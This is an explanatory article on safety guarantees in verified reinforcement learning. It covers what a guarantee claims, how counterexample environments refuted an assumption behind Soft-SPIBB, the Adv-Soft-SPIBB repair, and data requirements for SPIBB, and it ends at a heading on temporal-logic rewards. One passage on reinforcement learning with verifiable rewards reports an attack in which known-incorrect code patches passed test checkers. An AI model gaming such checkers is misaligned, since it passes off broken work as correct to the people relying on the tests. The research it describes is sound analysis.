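# Counterexamples and negative results in verified reinforcement learning

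## What a safety guarantee claims and what would refute it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many rounds it looks for a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. Engineers have applied the technique to board games, robots and self-driving cars. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee safety, because the agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn, and even a fully trained agent will allow a rare accident if avoiding it would lose more reward than the accident would.

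In verified reinforcement learning, a guarantee is a theorem that a method's policy satisfies a stated safety property under stated assumptions. Some published guarantees rest on assumptions that fail in very simple environments, or on proofs with an invalid step. For some goals, no guarantee of the desired kind can exist. These negative results establish different things, and the differences are hard to see without a clear idea of what a guarantee means.

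### A drone with two routes

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

Take a delivery drone at its depot. The short route leads through a gap between two buildings and takes one step. With probability 0.95 the drone arrives and earns a reward of 10; with probability 0.05 the wind pushes it into a wall and the episode ends with no reward. The long route goes round the buildings, takes two steps, never fails, and also earns 10 on arrival. (The drone in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an introductory article on one family of methods, flies over a larger grid, with the same 5% chance that the wind displaces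 it.)

A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, where a reward received t steps after the first is multiplied by γ^t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of a policy in a state is the expected return from that state. With γ = 0.9, the policy "always short" has the value 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 at the depot, and "always long" has 0.9 × 10 = 9. So the best policy by the ordinary standard of highest value crashes one time in twenty. With γ = 0.96, "always long" has the value 9.6, so the best policy is now the safe one, even though only the discount factor has changed.

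One remedy is an explicit limit on crashes. A policy that takes the short route with probability q is worth 9 + 0.5q (at γ = 0.9) and crashes with probability 0.05q. If the crash probability may not exceed 0.01, the best choice is q = 0.2, worth 9.1. This is a constrained MDP, in which the environment returns costs as well as rewards and the agent maximises reward among the policies whose expected total cost stays under a threshold. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes it as the most popular way to model the problem. The calculation above assumes that the short route's crash probability, 0.05, is known. An agent that has to estimate it from experience can get it wrong, and many guarantees are about what happens in that case.

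### What "verified" means

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) defines verified AI as the goal of building systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness with respect to mathematically specified requirements. The formal version of these requirements is the specification. A verifier, in the paper's sense, takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and the specification, and answers yes or no. A "yes" may rest on a proof on paper or on model checking, in which an algorithm works through the possible behaviours of the model.

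Papers differ on when a safety guarantee has to hold. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses its title phrase only for methods that already satisfy the specification during learning, and excludes work that only verifies a policy after training. A counterexample can refute the claims made for either kind of method.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has a similar name but is a different line of work. A language model produces an answer, and a program sets the reward by comparing the answer with a reference or running it against a set of tests (Gupta and Joshi, 2026, *Checking the Checkers*). The term was introduced with Tülu 3, a training recipe for language models, and the model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. The program checks only individual answers, so nothing is proved about the trained policy. The checker can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi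 cite an attack that, on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of programming problems, found a known-incorrect patch that still passed the tests.

Methods with a guarantee in the proof sense fall into a few families. Safe policy improvement uses data from an existing policy, the baseline, and departs from that policy only as far as the data support it. Another family derives the reward from a specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for requirements over time such as "always avoid b" or "eventually stay in g", so that no engineer has to invent a reward. Risk-averse methods replace the average return with a measure of bad outcomes, often the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 0.1, "always short" scores only 5 in the drone example, since half of its worst tenth are crashes, while "always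 long" still scores 9. A shield blocks actions that are too dangerous according to a model of the environment. A certificate is a function over the states whose properties prove a controller stable or safe. For example, a Lyapunov function decreases along every run, which shows that the system settles down, while a barrier function shows that the system never enters the unsafe states.

### One guarantee in full

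Safe policy improvement supplies a good specimen. A plant has run for years under some conventional controller, and its engineers want a better policy from the recorded data alone, without the risk of ending up much worse off. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, prove a theorem for this case. Written with all its quantifiers, it says that for every finite MDP $M$ with bounded rewards, every baseline policy $\pi_b$, every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

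$$\Pr_{D \sim \pi_b}\Big[\ \text{for every state } s:\ \ V_M^{\pi_D}(s) \ \ge\ V_M^{\pi_b}(s) - \frac{\varepsilon\, G_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\ \Big] \ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Here $D$ is the data set the baseline happens to produce, $\pi_D$ is the policy the method computes from it, $V$ is the value, and $G_{\max}$ is a bound on the size of any return.

The words "for every finite MDP" specify which environments the theorem covers. The size of this class makes the theorem useful to someone who does not know the true transition probabilities, but it also makes the theorem easier to refute, because one finite MDP where the guarantee fails is enough.

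The theorem requires the algorithm's new policy, $\pi_D$, to meet two conditions. In each state, its deviations from the baseline, each weighted by the uncertainty about that action, must add up to at most $\varepsilon$. It must also choose actions that are on average at least as good as the baseline's, judged by the returns in the data. The theorem does not apply to a method that meets only one of these conditions.

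The guarantee also assumes that the recorded returns used to estimate the value of a given state and action are independent of one another. Returns from overlapping stretches of one long recording generally are not. Other guarantees depend on an assumption about the environment. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that from every safe state, some sequence of actions keeps all later states safe. If a designer marks a spot halfway through the drone's gap as safe, but every action from that spot carries some chance of hitting the wall, the assumption is false and the proof does not apply to this drone.

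The position of "for every state" also matters. Because it is inside the square brackets, a data set counts as good only if it is good for all states at once. If it were outside, each state could have its own bad data sets. With δ = 0.05 and twenty states, every data set could then be bad for at least one state.

Finally, a guarantee is vacuous if the loss it permits is so large that no policy could exceed it. For the drone, $G_{\max}$ = 10 and γ = 0.9, so with ε = 0.1 the theorem permits a loss of 0.1 × 10 / 0.1 = 10. Every policy in that MDP has a value between 0 and 10 in every state, so the bound is correct but excludes nothing. With ε = 0.005 the permitted loss is 0.5, which is a meaningful limit, but the policy may then hardly move away from the baseline unless there is a lot of data.

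### Where the probability comes from, and what property it covers

The 1 − δ in this theorem is a probability over data sets. Suppose δ = 0.05 and a hundred plants each apply the method once. On average, up to five may get a policy that breaks the bound, and they keep that policy until someone replaces it. A 95% guarantee over episodes would instead allow each plant's policy to fail in about one episode in twenty. Shields with probabilistic guarantees are of this second kind because they limit the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. If a method explores randomly, the probability can also be over training runs, and the theorem then holds for all but some fraction of them. A test has to repeat whatever the probability is over, so testing a claim about data sets requires training on many data sets rather than running a thousand episodes with one trained policy.

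Some guarantees are not probabilistic. When the repair method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) succeeds, it returns a controller for which no run from the given set of initial states enters the unsafe set during the first H steps. This guarantee is strict, but it covers only one controller in one model. According to Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, it is still an open question whether guarantees should apply to the policy, to the policy together with its environment, or to a set of possible environments.

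The same survey distinguishes properties of a single decision from properties of a whole run. "With an obstacle straight ahead, the robot never chooses *forward*" is a property of a single decision, and a verifier can check it without a model of the environment. Proving it doesn't guarantee that the robot never collides, because small errors can add up over many steps.

Properties of whole runs also differ in whether they limit an average or a probability. A policy that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred, and none in the others, satisfies a limit of 1 on expected cost. It fails the stricter requirement, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists separately, that the total cost stay under the limit with probability 1. A limit on expected cost can sometimes guarantee a limit on probability. For episodes with T + 1 states, *Towards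 Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one. Without discounting, the total cost is the number of unsafe states minus δ. If its expectation is at most 0, the expected number of unsafe states is at most δ, and so is the probability of meeting any unsafe state. The converse fails, because a policy that enters the unsafe region with probability δ and then stays there for two steps satisfies the limit on probability but violates the limit on cost. An example that violates the cost constraint is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the probability is too high.

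### What a refutation can aim at

Consider a two-line argument about the drone.

1. No wind ever blows in this district.
2. Therefore a drone that always takes the long route never hits a wall.

Line 1 is false, but line 2 is still true because the wind in this MDP matters only in the gap. Pointing out the wind therefore invalidates the proof without refuting the claim. If "long" is replaced with "short", the same false assumption leads to a false conclusion. Showing that an assumption fails is thus not enough to determine whether the method is unsafe.

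A safety conclusion can hold even where an assumption used to prove it fails. Scholl and colleagues refuted an assumption behind an earlier theorem on a method called Soft-SPIBB, using an MDP in which the agent never has more than one action to choose from. Such an MDP has only one policy, so the new policy is identical to the baseline, its loss is exactly zero, and the safety conclusion holds trivially. They are right that the theorem "cannot be relied upon", but their statement that the algorithms are "not provably safe" goes too far if it is taken to mean that no proof could ever be found.

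Refuting the conclusion takes more work. It requires an environment that meets every assumption but where the method still violates the safety property, with probability greater than δ if the guarantee is probabilistic. The proof must then contain a mistake, even if nobody has found it.

A reader may instead find an invalid step in a proof without having a counterexample. The theorem is then unproved, but a different argument may still prove it. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof, can rule out such errors. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) used Lean 4, one such program, to verify that two classic learning algorithms, Q-learning and linear temporal difference learning, converge with probability 1. But as Gupta and Joshi note, Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement encodes the intended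 problem.

A counterexample can also target the implementation. A proof about a policy may not hold for the program that runs it, because theorems are about real numbers and exact algorithms, while computers round. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verifies policies in the form of decision trees and compares each tree with a pruned version that has fewer nodes but, by construction, chooses the same actions. The number of steps that the verifier could prove safe still differed slightly between the two, because of rounding near the points where the tree splits. The difference did no harm in this case.

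Finally, even if the proof is valid, the product may be useless or dangerous because the specification doesn't match what people wanted. If the drone has a third action, "wait", it can satisfy the specification "never hit a wall" by never leaving the depot. Labels cause a similar problem. A shield can keep the agent out of every state marked "collision", but, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, it cannot ensure that a vision system recognises the object in front of it.

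### Two senses of "counterexample", and two other kinds of evidence

In mathematics a counterexample to "for every MDP, …" is an MDP. In formal verification the word usually means something else. Seshia and colleagues use it for what a verifier returns along with the answer "no", an error trace, which is an execution of the system that violates the specification. Papers on verified reinforcement learning use both senses, sometimes without saying which. It helps to have two names: a counterexample environment is an MDP in which an assumption or a conclusion of a guarantee is false, and a violating run is a sequence of states and actions in which a given policy breaks its specification. (For properties of a single decision, the verifier's counterexample shrinks to one state in which the policy picks a forbidden action.)

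A counterexample environment refutes a general theorem even if the environment is artificial. It does not show how often such environments occur, and researchers usually respond by narrowing the class of environments the theorem covers or by adding a condition. A run that violates the safety property gives no evidence about other policies, but an engineer can replay it.

What a run can refute depends on the specification. The run "depot, short route, wall" refutes "this policy never hits a wall". To refute a limit on the probability of a violation, one adds up the probabilities of violating runs until the total exceeds the limit. Under "always short", the run above has probability 0.05, so it refutes a limit of 0.01 but not one of 0.05. No finite run can refute a requirement such as "the drone eventually delivers", because a drone that has waited for an hour might still set off. The violating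 run must be infinite, such as a loop in which the drone waits forever.

A verifier may report a spurious counterexample, a violation that cannot actually occur. This can happen because verifiers often replace the true set of reachable states with a larger, simpler one. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, the policy is safe, but if it does contain one, that state may not be reachable in the original system. König and colleagues say that a "safe" verdict from their tool is always a proof, while an "unsafe" one may be inaccurate. They checked how much this matters on a benchmark in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and found a concrete failing episode in 98.6% of the regions of starting positions that the tool did not prove safe.

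An impossibility theorem covers every method in a class, including methods not yet invented. The drone example gives a simple one. Suppose all the data come from a baseline that always took the long route. In a calm world the short route always succeeds and is worth 10, while in a stormy world it always fails and is worth 0. The data look the same in both worlds, so any method that learns from these data alone takes the short route with the same probability q in both. With γ = 0.9, its loss relative to the best policy is 1 − q in the calm world and 9q in the stormy one. The larger of these losses is smallest at q = 0.1, where both are 0.9. Hence no method in this class can guarantee a loss below 0.9 in both worlds. The theorem applies only to this class and this guarantee. It does not cover a method that may make one test flight, or one that guarantees only to do no worse than the baseline,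 which it can achieve by copying the baseline.

Benchmark scores are the weakest of the four, both for supporting a safety claim and for refuting one. König and colleagues examined six policies for CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, all with nearly the maximum average return. Their verifier could not prove any of the six safe for the full 200 steps, and they found failing episodes for two. One of those two failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have roughly a one in 8,000 chance of finding such a failure. An earlier proof method for such policies checked only the first 10 steps, over which all six pass.

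A poor score refutes a guarantee only if the guarantee was about the score. When König and colleagues retrained their CartPole policies on the failures the verifier had found, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, while the average return fell from 496 to 423.

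## Testing the assumption a proof rests on: safe policy improvement from recorded data

To check a published guarantee, a reader can start with its assumptions, because a small MDP and a few lines of arithmetic are often enough to show that one of them is false. Soft-SPIBB, a method for safe policy improvement, is a good example. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) presented it as provably safe, and two later works repeated the claim before Scholl and colleagues tested the assumption behind the proof.

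### How far to trust the data

The engineers in the plant example want a new policy π that, with probability at least 1 − δ over data sets, falls short of the baseline by at most a permitted loss ζ. A "safe policy improvement" therefore need not be an improvement, as the definition in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit. Nadjahi and colleagues require the bound to hold in every state, while some later papers require it only in the initial state. The engineers also have to know the baseline's action probabilities or estimate them from the data.

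The simplest approach estimates transition probabilities by counting. If the baseline took an action in some state ten times and the system moved to a good state eight of those times, the estimated probability of that outcome is 0.8. A program builds an estimated MDP from these counts and computes the best policy in it. This is dangerous with little data, because an action that the baseline tried only once, with a lucky outcome, looks perfect in the estimated MDP, and the program will choose such actions because it looks for the highest value. When Scholl and colleagues ran this approach on one of their benchmarks, its average performance over the worst 1% of runs was too low to fit on their chart.

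SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, avoids this with a threshold, $N_\wedge$. Under the rule introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), if the data contain a state-action pair (an action taken in a particular state) too few times, the new policy must choose that action with the same probability as the baseline. It can move the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action looks best. Its theorem permits a loss of

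$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} ,$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and $V_{\max}$ bounds the size of any value.

A hard threshold wastes information, since a pair with one visit too few counts for as little as a pair with none. Soft-SPIBB replaces it with a budget. Each pair gets an uncertainty that shrinks with the number of visits N(s,a):

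$$e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} .$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated transition probabilities of every pair are off by no more than this, summed over all possible next states. The new policy may depart from the baseline anywhere, as long as in every state

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a|s)-\pi_b(a|s)\big| \ \le\ \varepsilon .$$

Changing the probability of a poorly recorded action uses up the budget quickly. The table shows one state with four actions. The SPIBB column comes from an example by Nadjahi and colleagues. The last column uses a budget of ε = 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.2 for actions 2 and 3 and 1 for actions 1 and 4, which corresponds to 1/25 as many visits for actions 1 and 4.

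| Action | Estimated value | Enough visits for SPIBB? | Baseline | SPIBB | Soft-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.775 |
| 4 | 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.225 |

Action 1 looks bad, but SPIBB has to keep choosing it because there are few data on it. Soft-SPIBB can drop it by using 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 of its error budget, and has just enough of the budget left at the end to choose the promising action 4 slightly more often.

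### Why the proof needs uncertainty to stay under control

Keeping to the budget limits how far the new policy strays from the baseline. It does not by itself limit the loss, because errors travel backwards through an MDP: if the estimated value of a state is wrong, so is the estimated value of every action that leads there. Nadjahi and colleagues dealt with this by an assumption. There must be a constant κ < 1/γ such that, for every state-action pair,

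$$\sum_{s',a'} P(s'|s,a)\,\pi_b(a'|s')\,e(s',a') \ \le\ \kappa\, e(s,a) .$$

The left side is the expected uncertainty at the next step if the agent then follows the baseline. The assumption caps this at κ times the present uncertainty.

The reason for the limit 1/γ is a geometric series. Measured in units of $V_{\max}$, the model error at the present pair contributes at most e(s,a) to the error in its value. The next step contributes at most γ times the uncertainty expected there, which is no more than κγ·e(s,a), and the step after that at most (κγ)²·e(s,a). The total is

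$$e(s,a)\,\big(1+\kappa\gamma+(\kappa\gamma)^2+\dots\big) = \frac{e(s,a)}{1-\kappa\gamma} ,$$

provided that κγ < 1. Otherwise the series has no finite sum and the argument gives no bound at all. (The new policy may also choose other actions than the baseline at those later steps. The budget caps the extra uncertainty at ε per step, which adds a second term with the same denominator.)

The resulting theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true improvement over the baseline in any state is at least

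$$V_{\hat M}^{\pi}-V_{\hat M}^{\pi_b}\ -\ 2\,\big\|d_{M}^{\pi_b}-d_{\hat M}^{\pi_b}\big\|_1 V_{\max}\ -\ \frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\kappa\gamma)}\,\varepsilon V_{\max} .$$

Here $\hat M$ is the estimated MDP, so the first difference is the improvement that the data promise. The middle term allows for misjudging how often the baseline visits each state, with $d$ standing for the discounted visit counts. (Scholl and colleagues reprint the theorem with a plus sign before this term, but the proof gives a minus.)

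With γ = 0.95 and κ = 1, the last term is 15,600 εV_max. No policy can lose more than 2V_max, so the theorem rules out no possible loss unless ε is below about 0.00013. Nadjahi and colleagues used ε = 2 in their main benchmark. At γ = 0.95, the theorem would have guaranteed nothing for that setting even if the assumption had been true.

Nobody can confirm the assumption exactly from the recordings, because it contains the true transition probabilities P, which the engineers do not know. It also contains the visit counts, which depend on the data, so it is a condition on the environment, the baseline and the particular data set together.

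### One state, one action

Scholl and colleagues showed that for every discount factor between 0 and 1 there is an MDP in which the assumption fails. In state 0 the agent has a single action, which leads to each of n terminal states with probability 1/n. Suppose the data contain N visits to state 0, $N_i$ of which lead to terminal state i. The logarithm in e(s,a) is the same for all state-action pairs and cancels, so only the factors 1/√N and 1/√N_i need to be compared.

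The function 1/√x is convex, so its average over several points is at least its value at the average point (Jensen's inequality). Hence

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N/n}} \ =\ \sqrt n\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt N} .$$

The expected uncertainty at the next step is at least √n times the current uncertainty. If √n > 1/γ, no κ below 1/γ can satisfy the assumption.

With γ = 0.95, n = 2 and 100 visits to state 0, split evenly between the two terminal states, the uncertainty at state 0 is proportional to 1/√100 = 0.1, and at each terminal state to 1/√50 = 0.1414. The ratio is 1.414, above the permitted limit of 1/0.95 = 1.053. An even split gives the smallest ratio. With 90 visits on one side and 10 on the other, it rises to 2.11. More data do not lower the ratio, which is still 1.414 after a million evenly split visits.

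Two terminal states are enough for any discount factor γ above 0.707. The construction uses five for γ = 0.5 and 101 for γ = 0.1. The result holds for every δ and every data set that contains each pair at least once, so the failure is not due to an unlucky sample.

The example still works if the n states are not terminal. This matters because one could argue that there is nothing left to learn in a terminal state, so its uncertainty should count as zero. If each of the n states has a single action that leads to a common final state, they become ordinary states with the same visit counts, and the ratio at state 0 does not change.

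The problem arises because branching divides the data. If 100 visits to a junction split evenly between two roads, each road gets only 50, unless traffic also reaches it from elsewhere. Scholl and colleagues therefore expect similar failures wherever one state-action pair is the only way to reach many others.

A baseline that strongly favors one action can do the same without any branching. Suppose a single state has two actions that both lead back to it, and the baseline chooses the first 90% of the time. After 1,000 steps, with 900 visits to the first action and 100 to the second, their uncertainties are proportional to 1/√900 ≈ 0.033 and 1/√100 = 0.1. The expected uncertainty at the next step is 0.9 × 0.033 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.04. This is 1.2 times the first action's uncertainty, and the ratio is again above 1.053.

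### How much of the safety claim is left

Scholl and colleagues tested whether the assumption also fails outside contrived examples, using the random MDPs that Nadjahi and colleagues had used as a benchmark. These have 50 states and four actions, and each action leads to one of four possible next states. They searched for a baseline and a data set with which the assumption held at every state-action pair, and found none for any discount factor above 0.6. The search proves nothing about instances they did not try, but the benchmark itself uses γ = 0.95, well above 0.6. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) summarises the result by saying that the assumption "rarely holds".

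None of this shows that Soft-SPIBB is unsafe. In the single-action MDP, the assumption fails, but the algorithm can only return the baseline, so the theorem's conclusion still holds. In the example with the lopsided baseline, the algorithm can choose between policies, but a direct argument shows that it is still safe. Every transition leads back to the same state, so only the rewards can be misestimated, by at most e(s,a) times the largest reward $R_{\max}$. A policy that keeps to the budget can then be worse than estimated by at most $\varepsilon R_{\max}$ per step, or $\varepsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Since the algorithm only picks policies with an estimated value at least as high as the baseline's, its loss cannot exceed that amount.

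The algorithm also did well in experiments. Nadjahi and colleagues varied the quality of the baseline and the size of the data set, and looked at the worst 0.1% of runs. The approximate version of Soft-SPIBB, which they recommend because it is much faster than the exact one, did slightly worse than the baseline only when the baseline was already close to optimal and the data held fewer than 20 trajectories. An engineer might reasonably use the method on this evidence, but can no longer cite the theorem to justify it.

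### The repair

Nadjahi and colleagues also proved a second theorem, which replaces the assumption with a condition on the new policy. Scholl and colleagues built their repair on this theorem after fixing a problem in its proof. The original proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the value computed from the estimated MDP. The inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded random quantities is likely to lie from its expected value. The computed value comes from solving a system of equations and is not such an average, and Scholl and colleagues write that they do not know how the inequality could apply to it.

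Their replacement is an estimate that really is an average. For each state-action pair, take the returns that followed its visits in the data and average them. Call the result $\hat Q(s,a)$. The repaired method, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, keeps the budget, though with a smaller uncertainty that lacks the factor $2^{|S|}$, and requires in addition that in every state

$$\sum_a \hat Q(s,a)\,\pi(a|s) \ \ge\ \sum_a \hat Q(s,a)\,\pi_b(a|s) .$$

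Nadjahi and colleagues call such a policy advantageous, hence "Adv". The theorem in the previous section has two requirements, the budget and this condition, and it limits the loss to $\varepsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ if the returns are independent.

The difference in value between the new policy and the baseline equals the sum, over the states that the new policy visits, of the change in action probabilities times the baseline's true action values. Under the budget, replacing the true action values with $\hat Q$ introduces an error of at most $\varepsilon G_{\max}$ per visit, and under the extra condition, the terms computed with $\hat Q$ are not negative. The discounted number of visits is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the new policy's value is at most $\varepsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ below the baseline's.

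The new argument no longer needs the assumption about the next step because a recorded return already includes all later rewards. In the MDP with one action, the old argument added the uncertainties of the two terminal states as though both estimates could be wrong in the same direction. The average return from state 0 uses all 100 visits, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

The extra condition can rule out better policies. Suppose that going left earns 5 at once and ends the episode, while going right leads to a second state with one action worth 10 and another worth 2. The baseline picks the better action one time in ten, so under the baseline the second state is worth 2.8 and, with γ = 0.9, going right is worth 2.52. A policy that goes right and then picks the better action would earn 9. But because 2.52 is less than 5, the condition forbids going right more often than the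 baseline does, however much data there are. Nadjahi and colleagues had dismissed this sort of constraint as too conservative.

On the benchmarks, Adv-Soft-SPIBB did almost as well as the original Soft-SPIBB, falling slightly behind only in average performance. The best performer in the SPIBB family was Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, a variant that has no safety proof and counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget.

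However, Scholl and colleagues had tuned these runs only for performance. The tuned setting was δ = 1 for all the Soft-SPIBB variants, so the theorem guaranteed its bound only with probability at least zero. They therefore tested the guarantee separately.

### What the bound permits on a river

The test used the Wet Chicken benchmark, in which a boat floats on a river that ends in a waterfall. The river is five squares long and five wide, which gives 25 states, and the boat has five actions, such as drifting or paddling back. The reward grows towards the waterfall, but a boat that goes over the edge starts again at the far end. The current and the turbulence vary across the river. With γ = 0.95, all returns lie between 0 and 80, so centring them around zero gives $G_{\max}$ = 40.

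The baseline policy steers for the middle of the river but acts at random 20% of the time. Its value is 29.5, compared with 20.7 for choosing every action at random and 43.1 for the optimal policy. With ε = 0.01, the theorem allows a loss of 0.01 × 40 / 0.05 = 8, so it guarantees a value of at least 21.5. This bound is nonvacuous, but it is only 0.8 above the value of the random policy.

Scholl and colleagues then trained on 10,000 data sets of each size. The performance columns give the average over the worst 1% of runs.

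| Recorded steps | Adv-Soft-SPIBB (Hoeffding) | Adv-Soft-SPIBB (Maurer–Pontil) | Guaranteed value, both versions | DUIPI | Bound for DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

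The two versions of Adv-Soft-SPIBB differ in how they compute the uncertainty. One uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the number of visits. The other uses a sharper inequality by Maurer and Pontil that also depends on the variance of the recorded returns, so an action with steady returns needs less data. The guaranteed value is the same in every row because ε fixes it in advance, and extra data only let the policy move further from the baseline.

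Every bound held in every run, which suggests to Scholl and colleagues that the bounds may be too loose. Tightening them lowers performance. With ε = 0.005, the guaranteed value rises to 25.5, but after a million steps the worst 1% of runs average only 30.9 with Hoeffding's inequality and 33.2 with the other inequality. The confidence level matters less, and with δ = 0.001 these averages are 31.9 and 34.9.

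DUIPI, an older method, looks far better in the last two rows. It estimates the variance of each action's value and avoids actions with a high variance. Its bound is less well justified, however, because it treats the values as normally distributed, ignores the correlations between them and approximates how errors spread through the MDP. The results show that these approximations caused no harm on this river, but showing the same for other environments would require a different argument.

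The theorem for Adv-Soft-SPIBB requires independent returns, but the data in this test form one long trajectory in an environment without episodes, so the recorded returns overlap. The 10,000 runs are evidence that the bound holds here despite some dependence, but they don't test the theorem under the conditions it assumes.

### How many visits SPIBB would need

SPIBB is missing from the table. Its theorem does not use the refuted assumption, but Scholl and colleagues left it out because of the amount of data it would need. Solving the formula for the permitted loss for the threshold gives

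$$N_\wedge = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta} .$$

For Wet Chicken, with $V_{\max}$ = 20, a permitted loss of 8 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 80,000 and the logarithm is 25.846. The new policy may therefore depart from the baseline only at state-action pairs with at least about 2.07 million visits. Scholl and colleagues report 1,832,114 for δ = 0.05. The formula gives that number for δ = 0.95, so they probably entered the confidence level instead of the error probability. Their rearranged formula also omits the square on $V_{\max}$, although their number includes it. The wrong count doesn't affect their conclusion, since the correct one is even larger.

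In each state, the baseline takes each non-preferred action 4% of the time. If it visited all 25 states equally often, a state paired with one of these actions would reach the threshold of two million visits after about 1.3 billion steps, or 41 years at one decision per second.

In practice researchers choose the threshold by trial and error. On Wet Chicken, a threshold of seven visits ($N_\wedge$ = 7) performed best. With that threshold and δ = 0.05, the formula allows a loss of about 4,350, although no return in this environment exceeds 80.

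Most of the logarithm comes from the factor $2^{|S|}$, which is there because an action might, for all the engineers know, lead to any of the states. Wienhöft and colleagues found a way to remove it. Any random outcome can be broken up into a series of yes-or-no questions: did the boat land on square 1, and if not, on square 2, and so on. They rewrite the MDP in this form, with extra states in between, so that each action has at most two outcomes. The rewriting takes place only in the proof, and the algorithm stays as it was. The logarithm becomes

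$$\log\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta} ,$$

which grows far more slowly with the number of states. For Wet Chicken it falls from 25.8 to 14.7, and the threshold from 2.07 million visits to 1.18 million.

The saving is greater in larger environments. For a hypothetical MDP with 100 states, four actions, values of at most 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the old formula requires about 100 million visits per pair and the new one about 21 million. Wienhöft and colleagues describe a tenfold saving at around 100 states, but their formulas reach that only at about 250. A further refinement replaces the general inequality with the exact distribution for two outcomes. This lowers the number again, but it stays above 10 million, which they call "infeasible in practice". In their experiments they too set the threshold by hand, then calculated which lower threshold their bounds would allow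 for the same permitted loss. On a small grid world, the policy began to improve with about half as much data as standard SPIBB needed.

Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, still describe that refinement as the best known bound. They use two techniques to get more out of the data. The first uses known relationships between probabilities. On a frozen lake, for example, the probability of slipping may be the same on every square, so a program given this information can pool the data from all of them. The second discards actions that cannot be part of an optimal policy, whatever the probabilities are. In some of their environments, the two techniques cut the data needed by a factor of a hundred or more.

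The drawback of pooling is that one wrong estimate affects many states at once. In three of the five environments, some runs ended below the baseline, and the drops were larger with pooling than with standard SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues point out that every drop stayed within the permitted loss. But with δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 200 visits, that loss was about 2,895 in a taxi simulation and 41.36 in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors. If a win in the game counts as 1 and a loss as −1, no two policies can differ by more than 40, so the bound is vacuous. Raising the threshold to 1,000 visits lowers the bound to 19.09, nearly half of the maximum difference.

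## Building an environment in which the method learns the wrong policy: rewards derived from temporal logic

The single-action MDP in the previous section could not refute the safety claim itself, because that takes an environment where the method has a choice and picks the wrong policy. The clearest examples concern methods that derive a reward from a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). Their guarantee is that a policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. A counterexample is an environment where a policy has the highest expected reward but not the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

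### From a formula to a reward

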